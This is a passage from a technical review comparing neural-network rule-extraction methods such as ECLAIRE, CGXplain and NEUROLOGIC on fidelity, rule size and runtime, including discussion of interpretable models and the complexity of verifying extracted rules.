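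Those figures understate the difference between the algorithms, because REM-D often needed a much larger minimum split size to finish. On MiniBooNE its setting was about 30 times ECLAIRE's, and the heavier pruning made its rules less faithful to the network. On XOR, REM-D exceeded the six-hour limit whenever the minimum split size was below 25. ECLAIRE's best setting was 2, and in the sample log the entire experiment at that setting took 71 seconds, including training all five networks, so ECLAIRE was at least 300 times faster. But on receptor status, where both methods used a setting of 5, ECLAIRE was only 2.6 times faster.

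Parallel processing may explain part of the smaller runtime gaps. ECLAIRE ran on up to six threads, and the paper doesn't report how many REM-D used. If REM-D used only one, the extra threads could account for the whole difference on the METABRIC tasks. "Orders of magnitude" is fair for small split sizes on XOR, where REM-D's substitutions become unmanageable, but it is too strong in general.

ECLAIRE is also far slower than PedC5.0, which took 87 seconds on MiniBooNE and less than five on letters. ECLAIRE took about 34 times as long on MiniBooNE and about 100 times as long on letters. Switching the tree-building algorithm to CART cut ECLAIRE's time on letters from 473 to 100 seconds but raised its memory use from 2.8 to 13.6 GB. REM-D with CART took 1,851 seconds.

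ECLAIRE was slower in later measurements. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, report that it took 6 seconds on XOR, 124 on receptor status, 175 on histology and 240 on MAGIC, which is 1.5 to 4 times the original figures. They used a different computer. Their average accuracies and rule counts for ECLAIRE exactly match those of Hemker and colleagues, so it isn't clear how much they re-ran. Their own method took 1 to 17 seconds on the same tasks. It avoids extracting rules from every layer by selecting a few informative neurons in one layer, which was the last hidden layer in these tests.

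The networks tested in 2021 were all smaller than those now common. Geng and colleagues argue that layer-by-layer extraction does not scale to Transformers, the architecture behind language models. The Transformer they studied has about 66 million parameters, about 500 times as many as the largest network in the ECLAIRE paper. Besides running time, the form of the rules is an obstacle. ECLAIRE's rules compare single input features with thresholds, which works for the expression of a gene, but a threshold on one of the many numbers that encode a word would mean nothing to a reader.

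### Trimming the work

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the computation ECLAIRE needs, all on MiniBooNE. Using half the training data roughly halved both the running time and the number of rules, and fidelity fell by less than half a percentage point. If running time had grown cubically, as the bound allows, halving the data would have cut it to an eighth, so actual growth was much closer to linear in this range. Using only every third hidden layer had a similar effect, with little loss of fidelity. They also ranked the intermediate rules by confidence, the share of samples satisfying a rule's premise that belong to the predicted class, and found that they could drop the lowest quarter with little loss.

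These savings are useful in practice, but they also weaken the case for learning from every layer. If ECLAIRE does almost as well with one or two of the MiniBooNE network's five hidden layers, using the rest adds time and rules but improves the results little.

The remaining control, the minimum split size, is harder to set. Raising it can shrink the rule set drastically but may reduce fidelity, and the researchers call ECLAIRE's sensitivity to it one of the method's biggest limitations. They recommend a value between 0.001% and 0.01% of the number of samples, but the best settings on their six tasks were between 0.04% and 0.5%. For the five smaller datasets, the recommended range ends at two samples or fewer, which has no effect because C5.0 can't split a single sample anyway. On MiniBooNE, the range is about 1 to 13 samples, but extraction took more than six hours at any setting below 0.05%,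 or about 65 samples.

Users therefore have to search for a good value, and the published running times don't include this search. The researchers tried 11 settings on MiniBooNE at about 49 minutes each, which comes to about nine hours for a single network.

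## How faithful and how short the rules are, compared with other methods

ECLAIRE took up to 100 times as long as the pedagogical baseline, PedC5.0. To justify the extra time, its rules need to match the network more closely or be easier to read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured fidelity and the number of rules on all six tasks, averaging the results over five networks per task.

| Task | Fidelity: ECLAIRE | REM-D | PedC5.0 | Rules: ECLAIRE | REM-D | PedC5.0 |
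|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 87 | 3,337 | 1 (no terms) |
| Receptor status | 94.7% | 92.3% | 93.0% | 48 | 1,573 | 22 |
| Histology | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 30 | 71 | 13 |
| MAGIC | 87.4% | 81.1% | 85.4% | 396 | 3,617 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.6% | 87.3% | 94.1% | 1,485 | 1,183 | 151 |
| Letters | 55.7% | 4.0% | 60.3% | 1,219 | 13,144 | 468 |

ECLAIRE's rules agree with the network at least as often as REM-D's on every task. The gap is widest on letter recognition, where REM-D does no better than guessing among 26 letters. ECLAIRE also produces fewer rules on every task except MiniBooNE, where REM-D could finish only with heavy pruning. On XOR, ECLAIRE's rules rarely use the eight noise features, while many of REM-D's do.

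PedC5.0 compares much better with ECLAIRE. ECLAIRE leads it by 38 points on XOR, but by only 0.1 to 2 points on the next four tasks, and trails by almost 5 on letters. The small leads are about the size of the variation between folds, and the researchers chose each method's settings on the test data. PedC5.0 also has the smaller rule set on every task. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE needs ten times as many rules to gain half a percentage point, and those rules contain about 8,600 terms, too many for a person to read.

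The histology fidelities understate the difference, because 91% of the tumours are of one type. The network's AUC was 88.4%, against 77.4% for ECLAIRE's rules, 74.5% for REM-D's and 72.5% for PedC5.0's. Since guessing scores 50%, ECLAIRE kept about 71% of the network's advantage over guessing and PedC5.0 about 59%. This is the best result for using hidden layers on real data in the 2021 tests.

On the letters dataset, treating the input features as an additional layer raised fidelity to 64.7%, above PedC5.0's, but also raised the number of rules to 1,842. The network was 95% accurate, so even this version gives a different answer from a good classifier about a third of the time.

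### CGXplain: a different way to learn the rules

Hemker and colleagues suspected that most of the remaining problems came from C5.0. Their method, CGXplain, still uses hidden layers but learns rules with a technique that charges for length from the start. They set three criteria for a good explanation:

- **Alignment:** the rules agree with the network and rely on the same features.
- **Complexity:** the rule set has few terms in total.
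- **Stability:** repeated runs on the same network give the same rules.

Fidelity covers the first half of alignment. For the second half, Hemker and colleagues rank the features by their importance in the rules, and rank them again by applying SHAP and LIME, two feature-importance tools, to the network. They then compute

overlap = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A_d,

where A_d is the share of features that the top d places of both rankings have in common, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lower places count. CGXplain scored higher than ECLAIRE on every dataset. But Shams and colleagues had built REM partly out of distrust of such tools, and agreement with them is weak evidence about which features the network uses.

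C5.0 picks one question at a time. Column generation, the technique in CGXplain, instead looks for the set of rules that makes the fewest errors within a limit on rules and terms. There are too many possible rules to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the best solution using only those. This solution also gives a weight to the errors that remain. The program uses these weights to search for a new rule whose corrections would outweigh the new errors and length it adds. It adds that rule, solves the problem again, and repeats until it can't find another such rule.

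CGXplain has two versions. CGX-ped is purely pedagogical. CGX-dec starts with CGX-ped's rules and finds the cases where their predictions differ from the network's. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict these errors from the activations, restates them in terms of input features, and keeps only those that raise fidelity. If none do, it returns the same rules as CGX-ped.

The tests included four of the tasks from 2021, as well as FICO, a dataset of 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. The FICO task is to predict which applicants will repay within two years.

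| Task | Terms: ECLAIRE | Terms: CGX-dec | Reduction | Fidelity: CGX-ped | Fidelity: CGX-dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 263 | 10 | 96% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Receptor status | 138 | 22 | 84% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Histology | 75 | 32 | 57% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| MAGIC | 1,513 | 12 | 99% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| FICO | 298 | 13 | 96% | 91.1% | 92.4% |

Hemker and colleagues claim a reduction of more than 80%, which holds for every dataset except histology. The reduction for MAGIC may be slightly overstated, because the paper lists 7.4 rules for CGX-dec and 5.0 for CGX-ped, but exactly 11.6 terms for both. CGX-dec only adds rules, so one of the term totals is probably a copying error. Even with ten terms per rule, the reduction would be 95%. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) point out in *CORTEX* that some users accept a number of rules that others find too large.

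CGX-dec's fidelity is at least as high as ECLAIRE's on all five datasets, but the comparison is only rough because the two methods were probably explaining different networks. ECLAIRE's results on the four older tasks are almost identical to those from 2021, while Hemker and colleagues tuned and trained new networks.

On FICO, the paper reports a fidelity of 92.4% for CGX-dec and 66.5% for ECLAIRE, but it seems to have swapped ECLAIRE's fidelity and accuracy. It lists ECLAIRE's accuracy as 84.9%, although the network was only just over 70% accurate. The row for PedC5.0 seems to have the same error, and no other method exceeded 71.4% accuracy. Swapping ECLAIRE's figures back gives it a fidelity of 84.9% and cuts CGX-dec's lead to 7.5 points. The table also gives PedC5.0 a fidelity of 89.3% on receptor status, but that is its histology score, and the 2021 figure for receptor status was 93.0%.

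The XOR result weakens the case for decomposition more than any other. XOR was the only task in 2021 on which using hidden layers made a large difference to fidelity. Yet CGX-ped, which ignores hidden layers, produced rules that were 92.4% faithful and 96.7% accurate, and CGX-dec added nothing. Bayesian Rule Sets, another rule learner, reached 91.3% fidelity from the network's predictions alone. PedC5.0 had failed because of C5.0, and using hidden layers was only one way to overcome that weakness.

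On the other four datasets, hidden layers raised fidelity by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Hemker and colleagues argue that these layers help more on harder tasks, and the largest gain was on FICO, the hardest dataset for the network. Only this gain clearly exceeds the variation between folds.

### NEUROLOGIC and xDNN(ASP)

NEUROLOGIC, Geng and colleagues' 2025 method, works from a few neurons in one layer, chosen by a purity score. For a given class and threshold, the score is the share of that class's cases in which the neuron's activation is at or above the threshold, plus the share of other cases in which it is below. A neuron that separates the class perfectly scores 2. NEUROLOGIC learns rules about the highest-scoring neurons. In the small tests, it used C5.0 to restate those rules in terms of input features. Its fidelity was higher than ECLAIRE's on histology (92.0% against 89.4%) and MAGIC (90.8%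 against 87.4%), but lower on XOR (90.3% against 91.4%) and receptor status (92.7% against 94.7%).

Geng and colleagues also report much shorter rules, but their comparison mixes terms per rule with terms per rule set. They list ECLAIRE's "average clause length" on XOR as 263 terms, which is the total for the whole set of 87 rules, or about three terms each. With ten features, no rule needs more than 20 terms, an upper and a lower limit for each feature. Geng and colleagues had taken their figures from a column of totals in the CGXplain paper. When they noticed that the ECLAIRE paper gave shorter lengths, they concluded that it had underestimated them.

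NEUROLOGIC's own length figures must be true averages per rule, since on MAGIC it has 6.0 rules and a length of 3.6, and six rules can't have fewer than six terms in total. Multiplying the number of rules by the average length gives totals of about 73 terms on XOR, 21 on receptor status, 10 on histology and 22 on MAGIC. These rule sets are far smaller than ECLAIRE's, but only the one for histology is clearly smaller than CGXplain's.

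Geng and colleagues also extracted rules from a Transformer that recognises emotions in tweets. Rules about neurons in its last layer were 80.58% accurate, compared with 80.59% for the network. Such a close match is easier to achieve with neurons near the output because they nearly encode the answer, but a reader can't interpret them directly. After the researchers linked the rules for sadness to keywords, the F1 score was 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a simple dictionary of emotion words. The F1 score combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

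Trieu and Son's xDNN(ASP) keeps the hidden neurons in the explanation. It produces a logic program in which conditions on the inputs determine conditions on neurons, and these determine the class. This avoids multiplying out the rules, but the program grows with the network, and Trieu and Son concede that it may be hard to inspect by eye. On XOR, its average accuracy was between 92.6% and 94% for five network designs, each with one hidden layer. ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65% to 99.5% on one of these designs. In 2021, on a network with three hidden layers, ECLAIRE averaged 91.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

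Trieu and Son's fidelity figures aren't comparable with the others because they are based on the overall accuracy of the rules and the network, not on how often the two agree. Their best program was 94% accurate and its network 96.3%, so the two could agree on as few as 90.3% of cases.

On a harder XOR task that depends on three features, an ordinary decision tree trained on the true labels was 52.3% accurate, while xDNN(ASP) reached 81% to 83%. This is some evidence that using hidden layers helps rule extraction, but the test didn't include a strong pedagogical learner such as CGX-ped. On the simpler task, using hidden layers had no advantage over CGX-ped.

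### Learning readable rules without a network

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining a trained network with a second model and would train a readable model from the start. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the network on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, while one that agreed on every case would make the network unnecessary.

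A doctor can partly get around this by running both the network and the rules on a patient and ignoring the rules when the answers differ. But Rudin's second point applies even when they agree. If a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could match its predictions well but be wrong about how the model works. Gene readings are often correlated too, so a rule may use one gene where the network uses another.

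Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. A three-rule model using age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in US courts that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin would forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless the deployer can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this requirement would probably exclude nearly all black boxes from such decisions.

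The argument for REM offers a partial reply. Shams and colleagues expect networks to find patterns that a simpler learner would miss, and would use one only where it does better. If the extracted rules then replace the network, they only need to be more accurate than rules learned directly from the data. The 2021 tests allow this comparison:

| Task | Accuracy: C5.0 on true labels | PedC5.0 | ECLAIRE |
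|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 52.6% | 52.6% | 91.8% |
| Receptor status | 91.1% | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| Histology | 89.7% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| MAGIC | 81.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| MiniBooNE | 91.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Letters | 63.1% | 60.8% | 55.7% |

Apart from XOR, ECLAIRE's clearest gains are three points each on receptor status and MAGIC. On receptor status, that means about 12 more correct answers among 396 test patients. PedC5.0 gets about half of each gain just by learning from the network's predictions. On histology, ECLAIRE is slightly less accurate than C5.0, but its AUC is much higher (77.4% against 63.5%). The network clearly helped here, although part of the benefit may come from the extra weight its training gave to the rarer tumour type.

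Column generation is a stronger readable baseline than C5.0. Hemker and colleagues also ran it on the true labels, without a network. It was 92.0% accurate on receptor status with 15 terms, and 82.7% accurate on MAGIC with 13. ECLAIRE's rules were about two points more accurate but had 138 and 1,513 terms. On histology, column generation was more accurate than ECLAIRE, at 91.1%, though the paper gives no AUC. Using a network made a large difference to column generation only on XOR, where it raised accuracy from 81.1% to 96.7%.

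*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) provides newer clinical evidence from data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Its pedagogical method starts with a population of rule sets, then repeatedly selects, recombines and alters those that best match the network's predictions. For comparison, the researchers also evolved rule sets directly from the true labels. They divided each dataset into typical and unusual patients in three ways and trained on the typical ones, which gives nine comparisons.

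When evolution selected only for accuracy, learning from the network gave more accurate rules for typical patients in seven of the nine comparisons. When it also selected for brevity, that number fell to four, and no difference exceeded 0.8 points. The short rule sets averaged between 1.5 and 13.9 conditions, and in eight comparisons their accuracy was no more than 2.5 points below the network's. This supports Rudin's view for ordinary clinical tables, but doesn't settle the question for METABRIC, which has about 1,000 gene readings per patient.

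### Why measured fidelity is not a guarantee

The fidelity figures all come from test cases that resemble the training data, and a network may behave differently on other inputs. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules from random inputs labelled by the network. On the breast cancer data, these rules were 2 to 7.5 points less accurate for typical patients than rules evolved from real cases. Their explanation is that the network is inaccurate where it had little training data, and that the rules copied its behaviour there.

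Checking a rule against every possible input is much harder. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied this problem for ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. He proved that it is co-NP-complete for rules that compare single features with thresholds. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check, but no known method can always establish in polynomial time that none exists.

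The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. The puzzle is a list of q clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Wurm builds a network in which each variable is an input between 0 and 1:

1. Two neurons read each input. One is positive only if the input is above 0.5 ("true"), the other only if it is below 0.5 ("false").
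2. For each clause, the network adds the three matching signals and caps the sum at 1.
3. The output is the total for all clauses minus (q − 1), or zero if that is negative. It reaches 1 only if every clause scores 1.

The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would also solve 3SAT quickly, and computer scientists have never found a way to do that.

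An individual ECLAIRE rule doesn't have to hold for every input, because other rules can outvote it. For the rule set to be completely faithful, the result of the vote must always match the network's output. Checking this is at least as hard in the worst case as checking a single rule, because a single rule is a special case of a rule set. Particular networks may still be easy to check.

Rules of this form cannot match many networks exactly, because they can only approximate a slanting boundary between classes. For numerical outputs, Wurm proves that no finite set of such rules can fully determine a ReLU network's output unless that output is constant.

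Test fidelity is still a useful estimate of how often the rules will agree with the network on similar cases, if the test data played no part in choosing the rules. Even then, if the rules matched the network on all 396 test patients, they could disagree with it on up to about 0.8% of similar patients, at 95% confidence. The test would put no limit on disagreement for patients unlike those in the test group.
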